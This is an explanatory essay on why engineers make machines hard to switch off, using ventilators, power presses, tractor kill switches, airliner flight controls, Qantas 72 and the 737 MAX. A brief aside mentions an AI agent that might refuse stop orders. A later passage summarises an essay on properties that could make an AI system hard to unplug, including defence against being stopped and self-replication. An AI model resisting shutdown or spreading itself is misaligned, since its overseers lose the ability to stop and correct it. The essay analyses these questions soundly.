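# Why engineers deliberately build systems that resist being switched off

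## What it means for a machine to resist being switched off

Shutdown resistance is any property that makes a machine harder to stop. A spare battery or a plastic cover over a switch counts, so the machine does not need a will of its own. Engineers build shutdown resistance on purpose into aircraft controls, medical equipment, security chips, nuclear command systems and some weapons, and malware writers build it into their programs.

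Whether a machine should resist being switched off depends largely on what happens when it stops. A mechanical ventilator pushes air into the lungs of patients who cannot breathe well enough alone, so stopping it can endanger them. In 2022 Philips Respironics recalled its V60 and V60 Plus ventilators, 56,671 of them in the United States, because a fluctuation in the internal power supply could restart the backup alarm controller and shut down the machine, sometimes without any alarm. *Philips Respironics Recalls All V60 and V60 Plus Ventilators for Power Issue* (2022), a notice from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), lists four injuries and one death associated with the recalled machines by mid-April of that year. In September 2026 the FDA warned that a loose cable connector could make another model restart. Nobody had reported a restart during treatment, but *FDA Issues Early Alert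 on React Health VOCSN Ventilator Reboot Risk* (2026) explains that a patient who cannot keep breathing unaided may die or suffer permanent harm unless someone quickly starts another form of ventilation.

Designers make ventilators hard to stop by accident. When the British government asked manufacturers for emergency ventilators at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, its *Specification for Rapidly Manufactured Ventilator System (RMVS)* (2020) called for at least 20 minutes of battery power in case the mains failed, and for 14 days of continuous running. If a patient on partial support stopped breathing, the machine had to switch to full ventilation automatically. It also had to sound an alarm if anyone switched it off while it was delivering every breath. A nurse can still turn such a ventilator off, but is unlikely to do so without noticing. The government also wanted a large label on each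 machine telling staff to have manual ventilation ready, so it evidently expected some of these precautions to fail.

An industrial power press, by contrast, is designed to stop easily. It shapes or cuts metal by driving a heavy slide down onto a die, and the operator's hands work close to the die, so a press that fails to stop is dangerous. *Mechanical power presses*, a standard from the American workplace safety regulator, OSHA, requires a brake that is held off by outside power, so a power cut applies it. On presses whose clutch can release in mid-stroke, a momentary touch of the red stop control must override every other control. If the operator runs the press with both hands on buttons, lifting either hand must stop the slide. The main power switch must be lockable only in the Off position, and the motor's start button must be protected against an accidental push.

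OSHA also puts a number on the value of being able to stop. The operator's two-hand controls must stand farther from the die than a hand could travel while the press comes to rest:

minimum distance = 63 inches per second × stopping time.

A press that stops in 0.2 seconds needs a safety distance of 12.6 inches. Some presses have a "full revolution" clutch, which nobody can release until the stroke is complete. For these, the regulator replaces the stopping time with the longest time the die can take to close after the operator trips the press. If the clutch has a single engaging point, that is the time the crankshaft takes to make one and a half turns. At two turns a second, this is 0.75 seconds, so the distance is about 47 inches, almost three feet more than for the press that can stop.

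### The terms

The *authorised operator* is the person or body entitled to stop a system under the rules that govern it, such as the clinical staff on a hospital ward. A *wrongful stop* is a shutdown that should not have happened, whether a fault, a mistake or an enemy caused it. The V60 shutdowns were wrongful stops. A *wrongful continuation* occurs when a system keeps running although its authorised operator wants, or ought, to stop it, as when a press completes its stroke after the operator has lifted a hand from the button.

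Five further terms describe what designers do about these errors.

| Term | What the designer arranges | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fail-safe | The machine goes to a harmless state, usually off, when something breaks | A press brake that clamps when the power fails |
| Fail-operational | The machine keeps doing its job after a specified number of faults | An airliner that stays controllable after one flight computer fails |
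| Fail-deadly | The system responds to the loss of its commanders by attacking | A nuclear force set up to retaliate after its leaders are dead |
| Tamper resistance | The device has protection against someone who physically holds it and wants to read, alter or reuse it | A security chip that erases its keys when somebody opens the casing |
| Persistence | Software stays on a computer through restarts and attempts to remove it | A malicious program that reinstalls itself at every start |

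The term "fail-safe" causes the most confusion because it sounds like praise for any good design, but it only makes sense where a harmless state exists. A press can stop harmlessly, but a ventilator in use cannot, so it needs batteries and backups. Even where a harmless state exists, it may be harmless in only one respect. The glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, defines *fail safe* as a way of ending a system's functions that prevents damage to specified data, property and life, but adds that the failure might still compromise security. For example, an electronic door lock that opens during a power cut lets people escape a fire but also lets a burglar in, while one that stays locked keeps the burglar out but may trap people inside.

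Fail-operational and fail-deadly systems both keep working after losing something they rely on. A fail-operational system continues its existing task when a component fails, while a fail-deadly system launches an attack when it loses the people who give it orders.

Tamper resistance is the least clear example of shutdown resistance, because a chip that erases its keys to resist capture has in effect shut itself down. But the same protection prevents whoever holds the device, sometimes its owner, from removing a function they dislike.

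*Lost link* is the state of a remotely operated machine whose communication with its operator has been cut. Its designer has to decide in advance what the machine will do then. A *kill switch* is a means of stopping a system quickly from outside. *AI Kill Switches* (2026), by Feldgoise, Chavez, Ji and colleagues at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, cites refineries and chemical plants, where automatic systems halt a process once they detect hazardous conditions. The paper also notes that the party with technical control of a kill switch need not be the technology's developer or owner.

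### Against whom does the designer guard the switch?

People who describe a machine as "hard to turn off" usually don't specify who or what might turn it off. There are five possibilities: chance faults, outsiders, people on site, the supplier and the rightful owner.

Chance faults, such as a loose connector, are the easiest to plan for because they are not deliberate. Outsiders such as thieves, hackers and enemy forces look for another weak point once an engineer has fixed the first. A spare battery that copes well with a power cut does not help if somebody takes it out. People on the spot are those within reach of the controls, such as a crew, a passenger or a visitor who leans on the wrong button. They are hard to guard against because the authorised operator is often one of them. A cover or lock that stops a visitor also slows a nurse who needs to use the controls.

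The supplier and the owner are less obvious candidates, but a theft of farm machinery in Ukraine shows how they can be involved. Russian forces took tractors and combine harvesters from Melitopol and shipped them about 700 miles to Chechnya, but Ukrainians disabled the machines remotely. The New World's *Everyday philosophy* column on kill switches recounts this with some satisfaction, then reports the writer Cory Doctorow's worry that, if this was possible, John Deere, which designed the machines, can switch off equipment it has sold.

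The thieves had the tractors, but other people could switch them off from hundreds of miles away. Suppose someone now disables the remote lock on a tractor, making it harder to stop. The change defeats the rightful owner if a thief made it, but protects the rightful owner if a farmer who had bought the tractor made it out of distrust of the manufacturer. The engineering could be identical in both cases, so inspecting the machine would not settle whether its shutdown resistance is a good thing.

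### Weighing the two errors

A guard on a switch prevents some wrongful stops and causes some wrongful continuations. It pays when

(chance of a wrongful stop × its cost) > (chance that a stop is needed and blocked × its cost).

Both chances must cover the same period, and the first should include only those wrongful stops that the guard would actually prevent.

In an example with invented figures, a pump keeps a road tunnel dry. Without a guard on its switch, there is a 2% chance each year that someone or something wrongly stops the pump, causing a flood that costs £500,000. The guard would prevent all such stops. With the guard, however, there is a 0.1% chance each year that the pump needs to stop, perhaps because it is sending polluted water into a river, and staff cannot get past the guard in time. The clean-up costs £5 million.

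Wrongful stops cost an average of £10,000 a year (0.02 × £500,000) and blocked stops cost £5,000 (0.001 × £5 million), so the guard is worth having.

If the chance of a blocked stop rises from 0.1% to 0.3%, the right-hand side grows to £15,000 and the guard does more harm than good. The same is true if the chance of a blocked stop stays at 0.1% but the chance of a wrongful stop falls from 2% to 0.8%, which reduces the left-hand side to £4,000. With the original figures, the two sides are equal if the guard prevents only half of the wrongful stops.

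A blocked stop in this example does ten times as much harm as a wrongful one, so the guard is worth having only while wrongful stops are more than ten times as likely as blocked ones. Engineers may not know whether they are. A fleet of a hundred such pumps running for ten years would produce on average one blocked stop at the lower rate and three at the higher, so an engineer who saw two would have little idea which rate was the true one. This problem is probably common, because the worst cases of a machine wrongly continuing to run tend to be rare and so leave few records to estimate from.

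The comparison works best for chance faults, because they occur at some rate, whereas attackers respond to what they find. A saboteur who learns that the pump has an unprotected switch beside the road may raise the chance of a wrongful stop from 2% to near certainty, which is a strong argument for guarding the switch. But if an intruder takes over a well-guarded pump, the guard locks out the people trying to stop it.

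The two sides of the inequality can also share a cause. A machine often needs stopping because something has gone wrong, and the same fault may have damaged the means of stopping it. For some presses, OSHA therefore requires that a failure inside the control system leave the normal stopping action intact and prevent another stroke until someone has made the repair. The V60 ventilators had the opposite problem, because the fault that could stop the machine could also silence the alarm meant to report it.

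The calculation also depends on whose losses it includes. A manufacturer that counts only its own may reasonably conclude that it should keep a remote lock on every tractor, but a farmer who could lose a harvest if the lock engages by mistake would put different numbers into the same formula.

### Four ways to make a switch harder to use

How many needed stops a guard will block depends on how it works.

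Some machines cannot be stopped during part or all of their operation. A full-revolution press, for example, must complete its stroke once the operator trips it. An authorised operator can no more stop such a machine during that time than a vandal can, so any precautions have to be taken before it starts.

A guarded switch works for anyone who reaches it but takes more effort or attention to use. The guard may be a hinged cover, a locked cabinet, a second button or the alarm on the British emergency ventilator. Such guards are good at preventing accidental shutdowns but do little to stop a determined intruder. They can delay the authorised operator by as little as a few seconds. The ventilator alarm adds no delay, so it can reduce wrongful stops with almost no hindrance to legitimate ones.

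Other switches work only for someone with the right credentials, such as a password, a key or a cryptographic signature. In principle this suits a designer who faces both enemies and legitimate operators, but the system checks only the credential, so it admits a thief who has the password and shuts out an owner who has lost it. The security specialist Bruce Schneier raised these problems in *I've Seen the Future, and It Has a Kill Switch* (2008), when the car service OnStar was about to let police shut off engines remotely and Microsoft was seeking a patent on devices that would accept broadcast orders limiting what they could do. He asked who would have the authority to give such orders, whether an owner could override them, and whether the authority could then override the owner. He also wondered whether a burglar might use a "no photography" order to disable security cameras. He thought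 such a hierarchy of permissions was comparatively easy to build in closed, specialised systems, such as aircraft electronics and military hardware, and much harder to build across phones and computers from many manufacturers. If he was right, failures in aircraft and weapons deserve particular attention, because permissions should be easier to get right there.

Finally, a system may receive a genuine order from the right person and still not carry it out. Many cars with push-button ignition do not respond to a brief press while the car is moving, because the designer judged that a driver who touches the button at speed has probably made a mistake. Most of these cars will shut off the engine if the driver confirms the order by holding the button down or pressing it several times. Without that option, the driver could not override the designer's judgement. An AI agent that assesses a stop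 order before obeying it also belongs in this group, though it might refuse for a far wider range of reasons than a car does.

### Hard to stop without a guard

Many systems are hard to stop even though nobody has protected the off switch. Oliver Sourbut's essay *Un-unpluggability* was prompted by a visit to the British foreign ministry, where officials asked whether people could simply unplug an AI system that became too dangerous. Much writing on that question is about whether a system would have a motive to avoid shutdown. Sourbut instead looked at what makes anything hard to unplug, with examples ranging from ant colonies to banks.

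The essay describes six properties. A system may gain power too fast for anyone to react (rapidity), or without anyone noticing the danger in time (imperceptibility). It may have so many spare parts that removing one achieves little (robustness). People may rely on it so heavily that stopping it would hurt them (dependence). It may be able to strike back at people who try to stop it, or deter them from trying (defence). It may copy itself or spread (expansionism).

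Robustness is the property on this list that engineers most often add deliberately. Sourbut notes that software engineers consider it a devastating criticism of a design to say that one failure could bring the whole system down, and that they plan for somebody pulling out the power supply. They usually add spares to guard against chance faults, but an operator who later wants to shut the system down has to find every spare. Engineers rarely build systems to copy themselves, though computer viruses are an obvious exception.

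Dependence works differently because it requires no ability on the system's part. A large bank or a power grid may have a working off switch, but those entitled to use it hold back because of the damage they would do. The people who would suffer that damage also have a reason to oppose the shutdown, so Sourbut asks who the "we" proposing to unplug the system is. When a commenter suggested that un-unpluggability was another case of capabilities outrunning safety, Sourbut agreed about active defences and many routes to replication, but doubted that dependence or robustness fitted the pattern.

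The V60 recall shows, on a small scale, how hospitals can come to depend on a machine that nobody designed to be hard to withdraw. Philips Respironics knew that its ventilators could stop without warning, but it advised hospitals to keep using them with a remote alarm connected and another means of ventilation within reach. In April 2022, the FDA reports, the company told hospitals that lacked these safeguards to weigh the risks and benefits of continuing. Presumably, withdrawing tens of thousands of ventilators at once would also have endangered patients.

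The remedy depends on why a machine is hard to switch off. If someone deliberately made it so, that person can be asked whom they meant to stop and whether the safeguard still stops them. If the difficulty comes from dependence on the machine, there may be no one to ask, and what helps is a substitute, such as a second ventilator by the bed. The distinction blurs when a supplier tries to make its product impossible to replace, because the supplier intends customers to find it hard to switch off even though nothing guards the switch itself.

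## Aircraft controls that must keep working after a fault

In a fly-by-wire airliner, wires and computers replace the cables that once ran from the cockpit to the moving surfaces on the wings and tail. When the pilot moves the controls, sensors turn the movement into electrical signals, computers work out how far each surface should go, and hydraulic actuators push it there. In *Boeing B-777*, Bartley (2001), a Boeing engineer, lists lower weight, easier maintenance and better handling among the advantages. Because the computers react much faster than an alert pilot, Boeing could also make the control surfaces smaller.

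Flight controls have no safe "off" in flight. Unlike a power press, which stops when it loses electricity, an airliner that loses its flight controls keeps moving at several hundred miles an hour, and nobody can steer it. Designers therefore have to make the controls fail-operational, meaning that they keep working after a fault. Pilots also need to be able to overrule a computer that is doing the wrong thing, and a design can meet either requirement without meeting the other.

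### The one-in-a-billion rule

American certification rules require that any failure condition that could destroy an airliner be "extremely improbable" and not result from a single failure. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) gives its current guidance in advisory circular AC 25.1309-1B, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), which interprets "extremely improbable" as a chance on the order of one in a billion or less per flight hour. The rules allow less severe failures to happen more often.

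| Class of failure | Typical effect | Highest permitted chance per flight hour, roughly |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Significantly more work, possibly some injuries | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people, or a crew too overloaded to rely on | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion |

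The billion comes from rough arithmetic that regulators did decades ago. Accident records suggested about one serious accident per million flight hours, and failed systems caused about a tenth of them. For new aircraft to do no worse, all their system failures together could cause at most one serious accident in ten million hours. The regulators then assumed, more or less arbitrarily, that an airliner has about a hundred potentially catastrophic failures, which left each a limit of one in a billion hours.

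A billion hours is about 114,000 years of continuous flying, so no manufacturer can test whether its aircraft meets the target. Engineers instead calculate the figure from component failure rates. The FAA warns that component data are rarely precise. It may accept a result that misses the target by a factor of three, but it generally does not regard a calculation alone as sufficient proof.

The ban on single failures applies whatever the estimated probability. Designers must assume that any one component can fail on any flight and show that the aircraft would survive. Except in rare cases where a failure is physically implausible, a manufacturer cannot justify relying on a single component by citing its excellent record. The FAA also counts several failures as one unless the manufacturer can show that they are independent.

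A spare part that has already broken without anyone noticing is another danger. Suppose that a catastrophe requires two failures, and that one of them can stay hidden from flight to flight. The FAA's usual limit on the chance that the hidden failure is already present is one in a thousand. The other part must then fail no more than about once in a million hours:

1/1,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 1/1,000,000,000.

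If the other part fails ten times as often, the chance of a hidden failure must be one-tenth as large. Designers can reduce that chance by having equipment test itself each time it powers up, rather than waiting for a mechanic to inspect it.

The FAA calls this whole approach "fail-safe design", although much of it, such as the use of backups, is fail-operational. The rule is mainly about accidents. The FAA excludes sabotage and other intentional acts from the external events that designers must consider, so a one-in-a-billion calculation does not cover hacking or hijacking.

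### How the Boeing 777 keeps flying

Hecht points out in *Safety of Fly-by-Wire Systems* that a single chain of components cannot meet the FAA's requirement, so every practical fly-by-wire system has spares. The 777 has three primary flight computers, each with three processors, or "lanes". Any one of the computers can fail completely without the aircraft losing a function. Four simpler units, mainly analogue, read the pilots' controls and drive the actuators. The flight controls have three power supplies of their own, which normally draw on dedicated generators on the engines but can also use other sources, including batteries and a wind-driven turbine.

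According to Bartley, an airline may fly passengers on a 777 for a day with one whole computer out of action, or for ten days with two failed lanes if they are in different computers.

Spares deal well with a component that stops, but one that keeps running and gives wrong outputs is harder to handle. Bartley gives the example of a radio altimeter, which measures height above the ground, reading 500 feet when the aircraft is at 200. The 777 has three of these altimeters, and its computers use the middle reading, a method engineers call voting. If the altimeters read 198, 200 and 500 feet, the computers use 200, whereas an average would give 299. A single wrong reading cannot move the middle value far, no matter how wrong it is. If one altimeter has already failed and the remaining two disagree by more than a set amount, the computers discard both, because two readings alone cannot show which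 is wrong.

The computers check themselves in a similar way. All three lanes in a computer do the same calculations at once, though normally only one transmits the results. If one lane's output is wrong, the other two can mark it as failed. Each computer then compares its command for each actuator with the commands from the other two computers and sends the middle of the three.

Voting is hard to engineer. NASA planned a similar scheme for the Space Shuttle, in which the computers would reject any reading too far from the others and take the middle of the rest, and found that "virtually nothing proved to be simple". A faulty unit can also send different values to different computers, so that healthy computers disagree about what they received. According to a summary by RVS, a research group in Bielefeld, a 2003 paper by Kevin Driscoll and colleagues describes incidents of this kind that nearly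 grounded a type of fly-by-wire airliner.

Voting also doesn't help if every channel makes the same mistake, so designers may use different hardware or software in each one. Ying Chin Yeh's 1996 paper on the 777 flight computer describes three similar computers, each with three dissimilar lanes. Bartley calls the nine lanes identical, but the two accounts are probably consistent, since lanes with different processors can still do identical calculations. Garlington (1996), a Lockheed engineer writing in an online discussion, recalled that all the lanes used the same source code, which three different compilers had translated for three different processors. This would protect against a flaw in one chip or compiler, but not against a mistake in the source code.

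Yeh later applied the idea to a design with two lanes per computer. His patent application, *Method and apparatus for obtaining high integrity and availability in multi-channel systems* (2005), gives each lane a different processor and compiler. An error common to all copies of one processor or compiler should then make the two lanes disagree, so that the computer stops sending commands instead of sending wrong ones.

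If enough equipment fails, the 777 drops to a simpler control mode. In Normal mode, the computers provide all their functions, including protection against stalling, when the wings meet the air at too steep an angle and lose lift. In Secondary mode, the computers still command the actuators but no longer provide such protections. In Direct mode, the four analogue units bypass the computers and follow the pilots' controls. As a further backup, steel cables move two of the wing panels, and the crew can adjust the tail mechanically.

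The aircraft enters Direct mode automatically if all three computers fail, and the pilots can also select it with a switch on the overhead panel. They can safely switch off the flight computers because something simpler takes over. The pilots must keep control of the aircraft after a fault, but no single computer is essential to that.

Spares on the 777 make it easier to shut down any one part, because the aircraft can do without it, even though spares can make a whole system harder to shut down. Some parts also have a harmless state to fail into. For example, two actuators drive each elevator, the tail surface that pitches the nose up or down, and if both fail, they lock it in place hydraulically so that it cannot flutter.

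### Why adding spares stops helping

Suppose that each of three channels fails on average once in 10,000 flight hours and that any one of them can control the aircraft alone. If the failures are independent, the chance of losing all three in a one-hour flight is

1/10,000 × 1/10,000 × 1/10,000 = 1 in a trillion.

This is a thousand times better than the FAA requires. Now suppose that 1% of each channel's failures come from a cause that disables all three together, such as a software error. The chance of this happening in an hour is

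1% × 1/10,000 = 1 in a million.

The common cause makes a total loss a million times more likely than first calculated, and a thousand times more likely than the rule allows. It also counts as a single failure under the FAA's definition, so the design would break both parts of the rule.

A fourth channel would barely help. It would cut the chance of all the channels failing independently to 1 in 10,000 trillion, but a common cause would still disable them all once in a million hours. If each channel were ten times as reliable and 1% of failures still had a common cause, this would happen once in ten million hours, which is still a hundred times too often. To meet the target with the original channels, no more than one failure in 100,000 could have a common cause. Nobody could confirm this by observation, since a channel that fails once in 10,000 hours would take a billion hours to fail 100,000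 times.

Longer flights weaken the case for spares a little further. On a ten-hour flight, each channel has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing, so the chance of all three failing independently is 1 in a billion per flight, or 1 in ten billion per hour. The risk from the common cause is still much larger, at 1 in a million per hour.

The example also assumes that a failed channel stops sending commands. If failed channels kept sending the same wrong command, two of them could outvote the third. The chance that at least two of the three fail in an hour is about 3 × (1/10,000)², or 3 in 100 million, which is 30 times the limit even with no common cause. This helps explain why each 777 computer contains three lanes, which let it detect its own error before that error reaches the vote between computers.

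Real designs rarely achieve the independence that the first calculation assumes. R.G.W. Cherry & Associates' *System Safety Assessment Course* (2008) notes that most systems with several channels use similar components, which tend to fail in similar ways. Software is particularly susceptible, according to *Reducing the Risk of a Software Common Mode Failure* (Ashmore, Hadley and Sharp, 2023), a paper from Britain's defence laboratory. Three copies of a program that receive the same inputs can hit the same error at the same moment, whereas identical physical parts usually wear out at different times.

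The FAA's list of possible common causes of failure includes fires, leaking fluids, maintenance mistakes and sensors shared by several systems. It also includes devices that protect equipment from overheating, because they may disconnect more than one subsystem. Cut-offs that protect individual parts could therefore disable a function the aircraft needs.

### Landing in fog

Automatic landing has the same problem, but a fault leaves only seconds to respond. In Category III conditions, the lowest visibility in which airliners land, pilots may see the runway only just before touchdown. After a fault, a fail-passive autopilot disconnects without disturbing the flight path and leaves the pilot to land or climb away. A fail-operational autopilot can still complete the landing, which matters when the aircraft is a few feet up and the pilot can see almost nothing.

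The FAA generally does not let a manufacturer count the rarity of thick fog when calculating the risk of a dangerous autopilot failure. If an aircraft is meant to land in Category III weather, the calculation should normally treat the fog as certain. For example, if fog affected 1% of landings and the autopilot failed dangerously in one landing in ten million, the manufacturer should normally use the one-in-ten-million figure, not the one-in-a-billion chance of both happening together. The manufacturer also cannot average a risk that exists only during landing over a long flight.

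Engineers were using different processors to meet these demands well before the 777. *Digital fail operational automatic flight control system utilising redundant dissimilar data processing* (1986), a patent application, describes a system with two independent subsystems, each with a two-channel computer. One channel has a single processor, the other has two, and the channels monitor each other. The system is meant to keep working after a first "generic" failure, which is caused by a flaw common to every copy of a processor or program.

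The pilots can still take over by disconnecting the autopilot with a button on the controls and climbing away. The fail-operational design only makes it less likely that a fault will force them to.

### Qantas flight 72: good computers, bad data

On 7 October 2008, an Airbus A330 was cruising at 37,000 feet between Singapore and Perth when it suddenly pitched nose down. The flight computers had commanded the dive in response to false data. The command lasted less than two seconds, but the dive threw almost everyone not wearing a seat belt to the ceiling. At least 119 of the 315 people on board were injured, 12 of them seriously.

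*In-flight upset* (Australian Transport Safety Bureau, 2011) traces the false data to one of three units that measure the aircraft's speed, attitude and angle of attack (the angle at which the wings meet the air). The unit began sending brief, wildly wrong values, or "spikes", and labelled many of them as valid. The other two units worked normally throughout.

Two of the three sources were good, but the A330's computers normally averaged the first two units' angle-of-attack readings and used the third as a check, rather than simply taking the middle value. If one of the first two deviated sharply, the computers used a remembered value for 1.2 seconds. This generally worked very well, but it could not handle spikes 1.2 seconds apart. Airbus had put the software through peer reviews, a safety assessment, simulations and tests in the early 1990s, and none of them had revealed the flaw.

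The captain pulled back on the sidestick immediately, but the aircraft did not respond for about two seconds and fell 150 feet. It then responded normally, and he returned to the original height after losing 690 feet in all. Less than three minutes after the first dive, the aircraft pitched down again, more gently, and again did not respond to his sidestick for at least two seconds. He flew to Learmonth by hand, relying on standby instruments, while false stall and overspeed warnings sounded continually.

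The faulty unit kept malfunctioning until someone shut it down, and it worked normally after a restart. Shutting it down earlier would have helped, because two healthy units remained, but the crew first had to work out which unit was at fault, and the stream of warnings made that difficult. Airbus later gave pilots a procedure for the same failure and rewrote the software. According to the ATSB, the operator's A330s had an interim version by November 2009.

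The design still met the certification standard. The ATSB judged the failure "hazardous" rather than catastrophic, and the standard allows a hazardous failure roughly once in ten million flight hours. This one had happened once in more than 28 million. A single event is weak evidence about a rate, but it suggests that the standard allows some accidents as serious as this one.

Investigators never established what had triggered the spikes. One possibility was a high-energy particle from the atmosphere hitting a chip, which the ATSB described as a continuing risk to aircraft electronics. In October 2025 a JetBlue Airbus A320 dived briefly without a command from its pilots. *Single Event Upset*, from the Belgian solar research centre SIDC, concludes that such a particle was the most likely trigger. AVweb's *EASA Issues Emergency Directive On A320 Aircraft* reported that, according to European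 regulators, the autopilot stayed engaged and the loss of height was limited.

In *Airbus warns A320 fleet needs software fix after incident*, Kammel and Philip (2025) reported Airbus's warning that intense solar radiation could corrupt data in a large part of the A320 fleet. Airbus recalled about 6,000 aircraft. In its replacement order, the European regulator (EASA, 2026) attributes the susceptibility to a software update in one of the onboard computers. An update can spread a weakness to thousands of aircraft much faster than wear or a damaged part could.

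### The 737 MAX: one sensor and a function that kept restarting

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed within five months, killing 346 people. Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea in October 2018, killing all 189 people on board (World of Aviation, 2019), and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed near Addis Ababa in March 2019, killing 157.

Both accidents involved the Manoeuvring Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose down when the angle of attack was high, the wing flaps were up and a pilot was flying by hand. It did this by turning the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail whose angle pilots adjust, or "trim", to balance the aircraft. Code7700, a pilot's website, suggests that Boeing wanted the MAX to feel like older 737s in manual flight.

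MCAS read only one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors at a time. Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610* quotes the Indonesian investigators' finding that this made MCAS "vulnerable to erroneous input from that sensor". If the sensor wrongly showed a high angle, MCAS pushed the nose down. Pilots could counter it with electric trim switches on the control wheel, but if the false reading persisted, MCAS could start again about five seconds after they released the switches. Pulling back on the control column, which stopped other automatic trim movements on the 737, did not stop MCAS.

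Boeing had classed an unwanted MCAS activation as "major", which helps explain how a design with one sensor could pass certification. The ban on single failures applies only to catastrophic failures, and even current FAA guidance allows complex systems without redundancy where the worst result is major. According to AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*, Boeing followed FAA guidance in assuming that pilots would respond within three seconds, but the Lion Air crew took longer. The investigators found that Boeing's assumptions about the crew's response were incorrect and, together with the repeated activations, did not fit the "major" classification. They also criticised Boeing for not telling pilots about MCAS.

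In effect, Boeing was relying on the pilots as the missing backup. The FAA does not think the chance of crew error can yet be usefully quantified, so safety analysts tend to assume either that the pilots will respond correctly or that they won't. They may assume a correct response if the warning is recognisable and the workload is not excessive. Under the 2024 guidance, manufacturers should verify with pilots and other specialists, and sometimes in simulators, that crews can act correctly in time. The guidance also responds to a law that Congress passed after the crashes, calling for clearer documentation of failures and of pilots' response times.

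Pilots of the MAX could stop MCAS with two cut-out switches between their seats, which disconnected the electric motor that moved the stabiliser. The day before the Lion Air crash, another crew used them successfully on the same aircraft. KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2018), the preliminary report from Indonesia's transport safety committee, describes how that crew's captain moved the switches to "cut out" and then switched the trim back on. The problem returned almost at once, so he cut out the trim again and trimmed the aircraft by hand for the rest of the flight.

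That crew did not record in the aircraft's log that they had used the emergency checklist for a runaway stabiliser. The final report, in an extract published by the Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives, lists this omission as a contributing factor because it deprived the mechanics and the next crew of information. On the accident flight, the electric trim was still moving the stabiliser near the end, so the switches were evidently not in the cut-out position. The pilots kept countering MCAS while handling several warnings and calls from air traffic control, until they lost control of the aircraft.

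The Ethiopian crew did use the switches but still crashed. According to the preliminary report from Ethiopia's investigators, the first officer called for the cut-out about two minutes after take-off. By then MCAS had moved the stabiliser a long way nose-down. The switches also disconnected the pilots' electric trim, leaving only a hand wheel to move the stabiliser back. The first officer tried the wheel and reported that it was not working, probably because the air loads at high speed made it too hard to turn. The flight recorder shows two short nose-up inputs from the pilots' electric trim about half a minute before the crash, so somebody must have turned the switches back on. MCAS then activated again and the aircraft dived.

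Investigators disagreed about whether the crew could have saved the aircraft. SKYbrary's *B38M, en-route south east of Addis Ababa Ethiopia, 2019* reports that the Ethiopian inquiry concluded the crew could not have recovered without a suitable procedure or training. The American safety board agreed that MCAS was a cause, but argued that the crew could have recovered by following existing procedures. Even on the American view, the cut-out switches worked only as part of a wider response that included controlling the aircraft's speed. The pilots had to recognise the problem and use the switches before MCAS had moved the stabiliser too far.

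### When the pilot and the computer disagree

Resistance to faults usually helps the pilot control the aircraft. On a 777, the pilot's commands normally reach the elevator through the flight computers, so keeping the computers working also keeps the pilot in control. The designers were guarding against faults, and they have little reason to make an airliner's equipment resist the crew, except in devices meant to exclude them.

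A computer conflicts with the pilot when it acts on a sensor reading that contradicts what the pilot is doing. Bartley distinguishes two ways of handling this near the edge of an aircraft's safe range of speeds and angles. Envelope limiting prevents the pilot from going past the edge, whereas envelope protection discourages it. The 777 uses envelope protection. If the pilot banks too steeply, the control wheel becomes much heavier, but the pilot can still bank further by applying enough force.

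Airbus uses limits more than Boeing does. A firm limit stops a pilot from stalling the aircraft by mistake, but it can also override a pilot who is right when the sensors are wrong. Qantas 72 suggests that false readings very rarely cause a dangerous dive on an A330. The stalls that the A330's limits have prevented are much harder to count, because a prevented stall leaves no accident to investigate.

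A single bad sensor could activate MCAS, which then kept acting against the pilots' efforts to correct it. Boeing's redesign, which the FAA approved in November 2020, compares both sensors and does not activate MCAS if they disagree. It also allows only one activation each time the sensors detect a high angle of attack, and limits MCAS's strength so that a pilot can always counter it by pulling back on the column. Comparing the sensors would not help if both gave the same wrong reading, but the other two changes would still let the pilot raise the nose.

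## Aircraft systems that the crew cannot turn off

Boeing redesigned MCAS so that pilots could always overpower it, assuming that the person at the controls is trying to fly safely. That is nearly always true, but a hijacker may be threatening the pilot or sitting in the pilot's seat, and a few pilots have crashed on purpose. Some designers have therefore put equipment beyond the reach of people in the cockpit, even though the pilots are normally its authorised operators.

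### An autopilot that nobody on board can disengage

In 2006 Boeing received a US patent for an autopilot that would take control of an aircraft away from whoever was in the cockpit. The European version, *System and method for automatically controlling a path of travel* (Krothapalli, Williams and colleagues), describes a system for use when "the security of the onboard controls is jeopardized". The system could engage automatically, or someone could engage it from on board or from the ground over a communication link. It would then disconnect the cockpit controls, draw on electricity that nobody on board could interrupt, or both. The aircraft would fly to a chosen airport and land itself.

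An autopilot that the crew cannot turn off would need a power supply they cannot cut, because pilots can often stop a malfunctioning device by cutting its electricity, and a hijacker could do the same. A password would not solve the problem, since a hijacker could threaten a pilot who knows it. Threats achieve nothing if the pilot cannot comply, which is why some banks fit time locks to their safes and put up signs saying that staff cannot open them. The autopilot would deter hijackers in the same way only if its existence were public knowledge.

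The same feature would also stop a crew that had a good reason to intervene. When false data made the Qantas A330 dive in 2008, the captain recovered and landed by hand. If an uninterruptible autopilot had been flying on similar data, he could not have taken control. Pilots generally object to such systems because they remove that last resort, and because anyone who could imitate the ground station could seize an airliner without boarding it.

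Airlines operate well over 30 million flights a year, so even a system that wrongly took over only once in ten million flights (an invented rate) would do so at least three times a year. Most of those flights would presumably land safely, but wrongful takeovers might still outnumber hijackings.

There is no public evidence that any airliner has an uninterruptible autopilot. AirInsight's *Revisiting Uninterruptible Autopilots* repeats a report that Boeing began installing them about a year after the patent, but nobody has confirmed it. Discussion of the idea revived after Malaysia Airlines flight MH370 disappeared in 2014. Some people have blamed such an autopilot for the loss, but the cause remains unknown.

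### Germanwings flight 9525: the captain outside the door

Airlines did adopt a simpler defence against hijackers after the attacks of 11 September 2001 by fitting reinforced cockpit doors. International rules require the doors on large airliners to resist gunfire, grenade fragments and forced entry, and the pilots must be able to lock them from either seat.

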